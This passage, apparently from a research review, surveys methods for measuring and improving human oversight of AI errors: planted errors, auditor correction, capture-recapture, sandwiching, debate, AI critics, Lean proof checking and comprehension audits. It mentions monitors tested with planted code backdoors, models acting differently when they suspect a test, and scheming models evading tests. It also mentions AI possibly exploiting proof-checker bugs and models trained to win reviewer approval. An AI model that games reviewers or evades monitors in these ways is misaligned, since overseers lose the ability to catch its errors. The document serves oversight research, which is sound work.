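The weighting can also magnify the effect of an unlucky sample. If an auditor checks only 10 of the 800 easy cases and finds one error, the formula counts it as 80. But skipping the cases that look safe can miss many errors. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked AI translations of ancient Buddhist texts by risk and had a panel of language models judge a sample. The study found errors in half of the 500 riskiest passages, but reviewing the riskiest fifth of the whole collection would have caught only an estimated 40% of the major errors.

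### When the auditor is wrong

Auditors make mistakes too. If an auditor flags a share d of the AI's errors and wrongly flags a share f of its correct answers, the auditor will record an error rate of

recorded rate = d · e + f · (1 − e),

where e is the true rate. Rearranging gives

e = (recorded rate − f) / (d − f).

Suppose the auditor flags 80% of errors and 5% of correct answers. If the AI is wrong on 10% of cases, the auditor flags 12.5% of cases, and correcting for the auditor's two flagging rates recovers the 10%. If the AI is wrong on only 1%, the auditor flags almost 6%, and about six in seven of the flagged answers are actually correct.

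In a separate test, Gun took documents on which twelve models all gave the same answer and compared that answer with an AI auditor's verdict. The auditor disagreed on 11 documents. Gun read all 11 and found that the auditor was wrong on seven, the models were wrong on two, and two were unclear. Treating the auditor's verdicts as the truth would have greatly overstated the errors the models shared.

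To apply the correction, evaluators have to measure d and f on cases with known answers, which requires human labels. Choi and colleagues asked whether those labels are better used to check the AI's answers directly or to measure the errors of an AI judge, which can then assess many more answers. On the exam questions, using the judge did not reduce the number of labels needed for 50 of the 56 pairings of judge and judged model. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, but a judge that approved every answer would have been right in about 81%, because GPT-5.5 was usually correct. Relying on Claude Sonnet 5 would have taken about four times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5's answers directly.

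The correction fails if the auditor is worse on the audited cases than on the ones used to measure d and f. Suppose the auditor flags 80% of errors on ordinary cases but only 40% on the cases the AI keeps, because they are harder. If the true error rate is 10%, the auditor records a rate of 8.5%, and the formula gives a corrected estimate of 4.7%.

The estimate also needs a clear definition of an error. *One note in three* (2026) examined AI tools that write up doctors' consultations and found that the share of notes flagged as faulty ranged from 28% to 97%, depending only on how strict the review was.

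### Planted errors

Evaluators can measure a catch rate directly by planting errors in the work and counting how many reviewers find. This works however rare real errors are. If the planted errors are as hard to catch as the real ones,

real errors missed = real errors caught × (planted errors missed / planted errors caught).

In the example, reviewers catch 15 of 50 planted errors and 6 real ones, so the formula estimates that they missed 14 real ones, which is correct. But if the evaluator plants only easy errors and reviewers catch 45 of the 50, the formula estimates that they missed less than one real error.

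Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took, and none of the systems' reviews mentioned its absence. Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the systems found them too easily, and Litvak made the harder set partly by deleting text. The catch rate therefore depended heavily on the evaluator's choice of errors.

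Litvak also considered using these catch rates to estimate how many errors of each type real papers contain. If reviewers catch 10% of the errors of a certain type, there should be about ten times as many as they report. This method can't estimate the number of errors of a type that nobody catches, because reviewers report none and multiplying zero still gives zero. *To Err Is Human* (2025) had a related limitation. It tested an AI checker on 90 mistakes inserted into research papers, so the catch rate doesn't cover any mistakes the papers already contained.

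Some industries have long tested their reviewers on cases with known answers. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. They propose that AI companies plant flaws, such as code changes with hidden backdoors, throughout the work of their AI agents and report the share that get past both AI monitors and people. Apollo Research, where they work, has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI with planted failures. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

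They also warn that such tests probably overstate real catch rates, because people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test. Reviewers may also miss a smaller share of errors when many are planted, as radiologists did when cancers were more common in the mammograms they read. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found a similar effect in an AI reviewer, which checked more of a draft when told that errors were more common. Planted errors should therefore be rare enough that reviewers work as they normally do.

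### Errors that surface later

Some missed errors come to light later, as interval cancers do, so an evaluator can wait and count them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies randomly sample AI-written code and analyses, and record whether each defect was found during review, after review but before use, or in use. The number found after review is a minimum for the number that reviewers missed. The paper notes that later checks may be better at finding the kinds of mistake people make than the kinds AI makes, in which case the minimum could be far below the true number for AI work.

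New systems also look better than old ones simply because their errors have had less time to surface. If a tenth of the remaining errors surface each month, 27% will have surfaced after three months and 72% after a year. A fair comparison would count the errors found in each system's work within the same time after its completion. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) call such measures lagging indicators. For errors that could do serious harm, the delay may make these measures useless as a warning.

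### Estimating from the overlap between two reviewers

Capture-recapture comes from ecology. Researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and later make a second catch. If few of the animals in the second catch have marks, the population must be much larger than the first catch. With two reviewers who find n₁ and n₂ errors, of which m are the same, the estimated total is

n₁ · n₂ / m.

For small numbers, statisticians prefer Chapman's version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1. Software engineers have used such estimates to judge how many defects remain after an inspection, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts. In an early application to 13 review sessions, the researchers could not check the estimates because nobody knew the true number of defects.

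Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 easy to catch and 50 hard. Two reviewers work separately, and each finds 90% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, or 50 in all. About 41 of the errors they find are the same, nearly all of them easy. Both formulas estimate a total of about 61 errors. Together the reviewers found 59 different errors, so by this estimate they missed only 2, but they actually missed 41.

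The formula assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first reviewer found than one the first reviewer missed. Here the second reviewer is much more likely to find it, because the same errors are easy for both. AI reviewers can have the same problem. In the median pair of Gun's twelve models, both models disagreed with the auditor about 5.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

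Estimating easy and hard errors separately would help in principle, but the reviewers find too few of the same hard errors. Each reviewer finds 5 of the 50 hard errors, and the two usually have none or one in common. Chapman's formula then gives an estimate of 35 hard errors if they have none in common, or 17 if they have one.

Reviewers with opposite strengths make the estimate too high instead. If the second reviewer finds 10% of the easy errors and 90% of the hard ones, the two reviewers have only 9 errors in common, and the simple formula estimates a total of 278, although there are only 100 errors and the pair has found 91 of them. A person and an AI that complement each other well can therefore be excellent at finding errors together but still give a poor estimate of how many are left. False alarms also inflate the total, because the second reviewer is unlikely to repeat them. Ecologists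 have the same problem when a misread genetic sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again.

### Consistency checks

An evaluator can find some errors without knowing any correct answers, even on questions that no person can answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) looks for sets of questions whose correct answers must fit together in a known way. For example, an event cannot be more likely to happen by 2028 than by 2030, so a forecaster who gives it a higher probability for 2028 has made a mistake.

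Checking a model for contradictions misses the errors it makes consistently. Suppose an AI checks 100 slides for cancer, then checks the same slides rotated, and gives contradictory diagnoses for 8 of them. One diagnosis in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so it has made at least 8 errors in 200 diagnoses. If all its consistent diagnoses were wrong too, it would have made 192 errors. Training a model to be consistent may remove the contradictions without correcting the errors.

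Agreement between different models has the same weakness. Gun changed one rule that all four models shared, so that limits in loan contracts attached to a report also counted. The share of reports with a limit rose by 2.6 to 3.0 points for every model, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. Comparing two models' answers shows only how they differ, so it can't detect an error they both make.

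### What benchmarks leave out

Many benchmarks contain only items on which people can agree. *EgoGapBench* (2026), a test of choosing sensible actions from a first-person viewpoint, dropped the 23% of candidate answers that two annotators labelled differently. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) discarded any geometry problem that its annotators failed to solve. Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of the labels in each of their collections to be accurate. Such rules are reasonable, since nobody can score an answer without knowing the right one, but they remove many of the cases on which reviewers are most likely to miss errors.

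This can hide a real difference between two systems. Suppose a benchmark draws on the 1,000-case example but keeps only the cases that two people, working independently, both solve. It will keep about 768 of the 800 easy cases and only 72 of the 200 hard ones. If each AI answers every case and reviewers check all its answers, they will miss errors in 1.7% of the benchmark cases for both the ordinary and the complementary AI. On the full set of cases, they will miss errors in 3.2% for the ordinary AI and 2.4% for the complementary one, so the benchmark also makes both systems look safer than they are.

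Filtering for agreement does not always remove difficult cases. *PADMÉ* (2026) used AI judges to filter pairs of answers from AI agents, which raised agreement among human annotators. The filter did not favour pairs the annotators felt certain about, and their average confidence on the pairs it kept was 1.5 out of 2. Benchmark designers could show the effects of filtering by publishing how many items they dropped and how well people did on them.

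Experts who cannot answer a question can sometimes help score an AI's answer to it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) asks specialists to name an option that is definitely wrong. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. An AI that answers wrongly will pick the excluded option a third of the time, so its error rate is about three times the rate at which it picks excluded options. The estimate will be too low if specialists mostly exclude options so implausible that the AI would never choose them.

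### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching as a way to test oversight before AI outperforms everyone. She suggested choosing tasks on which a model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then judge how well they did. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a language model give sound health advice, which doctors would then score. Because the experts can identify the model's errors, they can also see which ones the non-experts accepted.

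In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran an early test that used existing answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered exam questions, or questions about a long story they had only five minutes to read, while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. With the assistant they scored about 10 points higher than it did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The results cover only four people on each task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who did better unaided than the model and so didn't count as a non-expert in this test.

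The gain may not show that people had become good at spotting the model's errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that on the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. Much of the gain could have come from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy helps less as models learn more of what people know. In new experiments with GPT-4, Recchia and colleagues found no overall benefit from two simple forms of help. Participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

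Sandwiching is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who lack the expertise to specify or check software, and measures how close a method brings them to what expert supervision would achieve.

The design stops working once no expert is better than the AI. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the expert is wrong 5% of the time and the AI 2%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 6.8% of the questions. An evaluator who treats the expert's answers as correct will report that the AI is wrong on 6.8%, more than three times the true rate, and in 72% of those cases the expert will be the one who is wrong. Reviewers who changed the AI's answers to match the expert's would score well even though they made the answers less accurate overall.

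Researchers can postpone this problem by restricting the reviewers, as Bowman and colleagues did with the five-minute limit. People with more time then supply the correct answers. But such a test includes only errors that somebody can recognise, and success on those may not carry over to errors that nobody can recognise. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves formally that an evaluator can certify only distinctions it can draw.

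### What an evaluation should report

Someone reading an evaluation of a deferral system should be able to work out how many errors get through and on which cases. That takes four kinds of figures:

- **Errors on kept cases, by human difficulty.** Evaluators need unaided human answers for a sample of the cases the AI keeps. They should also report how many cases they left out for lack of a reliable answer.
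- **The catch rate given that the AI is wrong.** This should come with the false-alarm rate and the number of errors behind it, since a catch rate based on 20 errors is very uncertain. Overall accuracy is no substitute, since it hid the loss of human corrections among the assisted raters of Shi and colleagues.
- **The auditor's own error rate.** Evaluators should measure it on cases like the audited ones, and state the standard the auditor applied.
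- **Results before and after routing.** The two sets of results should use the same cases and the same reviewers, and include the errors people make on deferred cases.

For the complementary AI in the 1,000-case example, the main figures would look like this.

| | Before routing | After routing |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors on easy cases | 96 of 800 | AI keeps none |
| AI errors on hard cases | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
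| Catch rate, easy cases | 90% | not applicable |
| Catch rate, hard cases | 30% | 30% |
| Catch rate, all AI errors | 80% | 30% |
| Missed AI errors | 24 | 14 |
| People's errors on deferred cases | 0 | 16 |

Reported alone, the fall in the overall catch rate could suggest that reviewers have become careless. The separate rates show that they have not.

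## Oversight methods for cases that people cannot judge alone

A router can decide where to send each case by using separate rates for how often reviewers catch errors in easy and hard cases. The optimal rule gives each case to the AI or the person, whichever is less likely to err, and so counts all errors equally. But an error that a reviewer catches usually does much less harm than one that gets through. If a pathologist flags a wrong diagnosis, the patient waits a little longer for a second opinion, but if nobody does, the patient may go without treatment.

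### Three routes for a case

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that divides alerts about possible financial fraud between an AI and human analysts. It aims to minimise the expected cost of errors rather than their number, because some wrong decisions cost more than others. One model estimates whether an alert is real fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. The system then assigns a whole batch of alerts together, without giving any analyst more than they can handle. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4%.

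A similar calculation can include review. Suppose the AI can answer a case and have a person review the answer, a person can answer it, or a stronger and more expensive source can. The stronger source might be a panel of specialists, a laboratory test or a delay that lets the truth emerge. Assume that it is always right and that it settles every answer a reviewer flags. The expected costs are then

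AI answer with review = v + s · (e·d + (1 − e)·f) + M · e · (1 − d)

person's answer = a + M · h

stronger source = s

A review costs v, a person's answer costs a, using the stronger source costs s, and a missed error costs M. The AI's error rate is e and the person's is h. Reviewers flag a share d of wrong answers and a share f of right ones. The router picks the cheapest route.

In the 1,000-case example, the complementary AI is wrong on 10% of hard slides, the ones pathologists often misread. Pathologists working alone are wrong on 40% of them, and reviewers catch 30% of the AI's errors. Suppose also that reviewers flag 5% of the AI's correct answers, and that for each slide a review costs $1, a pathologist's own answer costs $3, and a panel costs $10.

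| Route | Cost if a missed error costs $100 | Cost if a missed error costs $200 |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer with review | $8.75 | $15.75 |
| One pathologist's answer | $43 | $83 |
| Panel | $10 | $10 |

In the first column, using the AI's answer with review is the cheapest option, at $1 for the review, $0.75 for sending flagged answers to the panel and $7 for missed errors. When a missed error costs $200, the panel is cheaper.

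Giving the slide to a pathologist is by far the worst choice in both columns, and would be even if the pathologist worked for free. Having the same pathologist settle the flagged answers does not help either. Of 1,000 such slides, pathologists flag 30 wrong answers and 45 right ones. If they then judge those 75 slides alone and get the usual 40% wrong, 30 wrong answers remain, as many as before. If they recheck the answers they accepted, they will find few of the other 70 errors if they miss them for the same reason each time.

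A panel is a stronger source than the pathologist alone only if its members do not tend to miss the same things. A different kind of test is often safer because it provides new information. Waiting can also provide new information, for example when doctors repeat a scan after three months, but the patient may be harmed in the meantime.

At $200 per missed error, review is cheaper than the panel if reviewers catch more than about 60% of the AI's errors. AI critics, debate and similar methods are meant to raise the catch rate that high.

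### What the AI should learn and what to release

A developer can train a model to avoid the errors that reviewers are likely to miss by weighting each training example by the average cost of an AI error on that kind of case. If a caught error costs $10, a missed one costs $100, and reviewers catch a fraction d of errors, the average cost in dollars is d × 10 + (1 − d) × 100. That is $19 on an easy case, where reviewers catch 90% of errors, and $73 on a hard one, where they catch 30%. An error on the hard case therefore counts nearly four times as much in training.

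Complementary training also favours the hard cases, and more strongly. With alpha at 0, Mozannar and Sontag's loss weights each kind of case by how often people get it wrong, which is 2% for the easy cases and 40% for the hard ones. The complementary AI in the example does better on the missed-error measure when it answers everything. It makes more errors than the ordinary AI, 116 compared with 80, but they cost about $3,280 instead of $3,680.

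Complementary training and missed-error weighting weight a problem differently when solving it is harder or easier than checking an answer to it. For example, people can't factor a large number but can easily check the factors, so the problem gets a high weight in complementary training and a low one under missed-error weighting. The weights are reversed for cases that people judge well alone but misjudge after reading a persuasive wrong answer.

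They differ more on which answers to release. The optimal rule lets the complementary AI answer all 200 hard cases because it errs on them less often than people do. If each missed error costs $200, the three-route rule sends all 200 to the panel, even though the AI errs less often than people. It would release the AI's answers only if the AI's error rate fell below about 6% or reviewers caught more of its errors.

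Missed-error weighting needs true labels for the hard cases, and those labels usually have to come from the stronger source. If a developer counts every answer that passes review as correct, the method trains the model to get reviewers' approval. The developer must also measure again how often reviewers catch errors after training, because the new model's errors may be harder or easier to notice.

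Alves and colleagues train the classifier separately rather than specialising it in this way, because joint training leaves the model weakest on the cases meant for people. The system then does badly if those people are ill or on leave and the AI has to answer instead. Missed-error weighting carries some of the same risk, since a model that makes more mistakes on easy cases depends on reviewers being there to catch them.

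### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that reads another model's answer and lists possible flaws for a person to check. Judging whether a flaw is real is often easier than finding it.

Recent evidence from peer review suggests that AI critiques can be very good. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 comments that AI and human reviewers had made on 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists checked whether each comment was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. The AI reviewers' comments met all three standards more often than those of the top-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers also made valid criticisms that the human reviewers had missed, and they were especially thorough in checking cross-references and code. These results do not show what share of a paper's flaws AI reviewers find.

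A feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests that a detailed AI critique can cover many points while also influencing which issues the human supervisor attends to. A flaw that the critique misses may then get less attention than it would have without the critique.

This matters most when the critic shares the first model's errors. Suppose a critic finds 60% of the errors on the hard slides and reviewers accept 80% of its correct findings. If reviewers also notice 30% of errors independently of the critic, the catch rate rises to 64%, just enough to make review cheaper than the panel when a missed error costs $200. Now suppose the critic shares the first model's blind spot in half of the cases and finds none of the errors there. The catch rate is then 47%. If the critic's clean reports also reassure reviewers, so that they notice only 15% of the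 errors in those cases, it falls to 39%.

The AI reviewers of the *Nature* papers repeated one another's points far more often than the human reviewers did, so adding AI critics may bring fewer new findings than adding people. Developers can better measure what a critic contributes by counting the errors it finds that both the first model and the reviewer missed than by testing its accuracy on a general benchmark.

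A critic can also miss errors because it lacks the relevant information. In a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), an AI wrote reviews of papers and a second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, checked those reviews for problems. The organisers inspected every review that o4-mini flagged. But o4-mini did not receive the papers, so it could notice a vague or contradictory review more easily than one that misdescribed an experiment. Inspecting only the flagged reviews would miss most misdescriptions of this kind.

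### AI judges of safety research

When there is too much work for people to assess, developers might also let an AI judge decide alone. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research in *TASTE*. A poor choice of project can waste months, and there is no quick way to find out which proposal was better.

They built the test in three stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions about AI safety.
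2. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
3. The test kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence in both scores. It also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

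The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs, which is only narrowly above chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on 77%. The other models scored lower, down to about 41%, and all their scores were within the range that guessing could produce on so few pairs. Some of them, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are among the best at other kinds of work.

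Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with one another's preferences 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for the judgements they were confident about after discussion. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal. A single researcher's preference between an ordinary pair of proposals is therefore a weak standard for training or testing an AI judge. The 77% applies only to pairs where one researcher had a clear and confident preference. Even for those pairs, agreement does not establish which proposal would have led to better research.

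The models also shared biases. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A vote among several AI judges would not remove a bias like this, because most would lean the same way.

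In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a proper chance to think. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. Fable 5's results partly support this objection, since it scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest. More time might also have helped the researchers, so it is hard to predict how the gap between them and Fable 5 would change.

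### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and attack each other's claims. Ideally, this narrows the argument to a point that the human judge can check. For example, two systems might disagree about whether a long contract allows early repayment. One cites a clause that permits it, and the other cites an exception 80 pages later. The judge then has to read only those two passages. Proponents of debate hope that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one, because an opponent can keep attacking its weakest point.

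Evidence from human studies is modest so far. When Jain and colleagues showed raters an AI argument for each verdict, the raters' accuracy hardly changed, though the test used only a single exchange and a model that had not been trained to debate. According to Bodkin and colleagues, methods of this kind have made progress in limited settings, but there is no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

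Debate rewards each system for exposing the other's mistakes, an incentive that an ordinary critic may lack. But a system can't expose a mistake it doesn't detect. If both systems learned the same false claim in training, neither will challenge it, and the judge may take their agreement as evidence that the claim is true. Using models from different developers would help where their training differs. A third source could also be used to check the claims that both sides accept, starting with those that most affect the answer.

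### Splitting a task into parts

Another approach is to divide a task that people cannot judge into parts that they can. Recursive reward modelling repeats this with increasingly difficult tasks. Developers first train AI assistants on tasks people can judge. People then use the assistants to judge harder tasks, and developers use those judgements to train the next assistants.

In the experiments on raters, splitting the task into smaller questions helped with some web searches, but the AI sometimes left out the question that mattered. That failure becomes more likely when one model both solves the task and divides it up, because nothing prompts the model to write a separate question about a step it has not identified as doubtful. A person could write the list of questions before seeing how the model divided the task.

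Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can judge every part correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion, because the conclusion can also depend on how the parts are related, as it does when studies share an assumption. Two tests that each miss 10% of scheming models will together miss 1% if they fail independently, but 10% if both miss the same models, such as those that realise they are being tested.

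Adding a question about how the tests are related does not remove the difficulty, because people would find that question as hard as the original task. Bowkis and colleagues argue that neither debate nor recursive reward modelling solves this problem well. They still consider better oversight methods one of the main hopes for automating safety research.

### Answers that people can check

Developers can also train a model to produce answers that are easier to check. In one design, a weaker model, the checker, stands in for the person and tries to tell right answers from wrong ones. The first model earns the highest reward when its answer is right and the checker can confirm it. A right answer that the checker can't follow earns less, and a wrong answer that the checker accepts earns a penalty. The developer also trains the checker on convincing wrong answers so that it learns to reject them.

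This method differs from training for approval because the reward depends on the truth as well as on the checker. It could also avoid the poor explanations that Wen and colleagues got when they trained models only for correctness. But the method needs true answers during training, so on tasks nobody can judge, it depends on the model continuing to explain clearly. If the two models share an error on those tasks, no label will expose it. A checker that resembles the first model may also be able to follow an explanation that a person cannot, so developers have to test the answers on people.

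A checkable answer also helps only if somebody checks it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review studies in which people treated the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers assumed an AI agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A developer could test for this by planting a few false citations and counting how many people open them.

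### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics offers a clear example of AI taking over work that people find hard while its answers can still be checked. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has passed an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software such as Lean does the checking because there are too many steps for a person. Mathematicians have formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the four-colour theorem, among others.

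A proof checker changes how the three-route rule applies. It can check a proof without being able to find one, and how persuasive the argument is does not affect the result. It rejects any proof with an invalid step, so its catch rate for such errors is close to 100%, and each check takes little computation. An AI can therefore fail thousands of times before it finds a valid proof, with almost no risk that anyone will accept an invalid one.

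In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had taken from it. Mistakes can spread this way when one piece of research builds on another.

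About 45% of the manuscripts, or some 325, came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. None of the three withdrawn papers included Lean code. Lean would have rejected a proof that relied on a false sign. For the roughly 400 papers without code, mathematicians have to find such errors by reading, and AI produces proofs much faster than people can read them.

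The checker is software, so it can contain mistakes. Lean relies on a small central program, the kernel, to approve each proof. Breitner (2026) describes in *Riemann con leche* how AI models became good at finding bugs in the kernel and in other proof checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a proof, though Breitner has not seen one do so unless asked.

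Lean's developers recommend running important proofs through several independent checkers, in the hope that a bug in one will be absent from the others. The same reasoning favours unlike critics, but it is easier to apply to checkers because people can write them separately. Breitner wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own correctness. Mathematicians used it to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

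People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Lean checks that a conclusion follows from its definitions, but it cannot check whether "prime" in the file means what mathematicians mean by it. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates this with seven tiny Lean files. One is legitimate, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one classifies the number 1 as prime. All seven build without errors. Inspecting the assumptions exposes two of the misleading files, and rechecking the proof with the kernel exposes a third. The other three pass every automated check because the trick is in a definition, so a person can catch them only by reading the statement and the definitions it uses.

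Someone still has to read the statement, though this is usually far less work than reading the proof. According to Xena, AI-written Lean code needs further tests before people can rely on it, and nobody has yet run them systematically for OpenAI's release. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large effort to formalize mathematics but warn that rushing it would probably do lasting damage. For instance, a poor definition in a shared library could affect every later result that uses it.

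The same division of labour can work for software when people can state exactly what a program should do. The person then checks the specification instead of the program. This approach helps much less with judging how a model will behave in use, where the hard part is choosing the statement to prove.

### Limiting delegation to what people understand

If no method helps people catch enough of the AI's errors and no stronger source exists, a developer can still decide not to use the AI's work. Some researchers propose basing that decision on whether people still understand the work.

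Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Users get little practice when an agent works well, and its frequent requests for permission lead to what they call "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve. Developers may then train later models on those careless approvals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, regular rotation of overseers, and practice to maintain overseers' skills. All of these slow the work, so an overseer with a tight deadline has a reason to avoid them.

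Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter measure, the comprehension audit, which tests the people responsible for a piece of AI research or software instead of testing the work itself. An audit runs as follows:

1. Independent auditors choose an experiment, a component or a change, partly at random, and study it in advance.
2. They call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice, so that there is little time to cram.
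3. The contributors explain the design, how the software behaves, how they made their decisions and what the results mean. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. To pass, at least one person must be able to answer on each important aspect.
5. After a fail, any release that depends on the work stops until the contributors can show that they understand it. Repeated failures can cost a whole team its permission to release anything.

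The contributors have to know what they built, why they built it that way and what they found. They do not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody can do that fully. A small number of random audits is enough to detect a widespread loss of understanding. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one that fails.

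Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of such a loss in public AI software projects. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor increased the code they submitted by 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for code with visible signs of AI use, and to 46% for other code. People could be commenting less because the code has improved, or because AI reviewers now point out routine problems. But we would also expect these figures if people were reading less carefully. Private companies may rely on AI even more.

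The audits would take little time, with a suggested maximum of about 90 minutes per meeting, but teams would lose more time by having to work slowly enough to pass them. Someone who reads at the earlier rate needs nearly three times as long to get through 183% more code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep up with the code that Claude produces. Companies can now get around that bottleneck by reviewing less, but a comprehension requirement would prevent them from doing so.

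People can understand a piece of work and still miss its errors. A team might explain an experiment fluently but share the AI's mistaken view of what it shows, and the team would then pass the audit. The auditors could share that view too. Planting errors would measure more directly how often people catch them, while an audit tests whether people know enough to have a chance of catching any. For research that is entirely beyond human understanding, a strict comprehension rule would block correct results along with wrong ones.

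Competition makes the delay harder to accept, because a company that pauses may fall behind others that do not. Bodkin and colleagues therefore think the strongest version would be a legal requirement on all leading developers, with auditors the developers do not choose. No company has yet tried the audits. The pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose could not stop a release, so it could measure how often teams fail but not how much the pauses would slow a company down.
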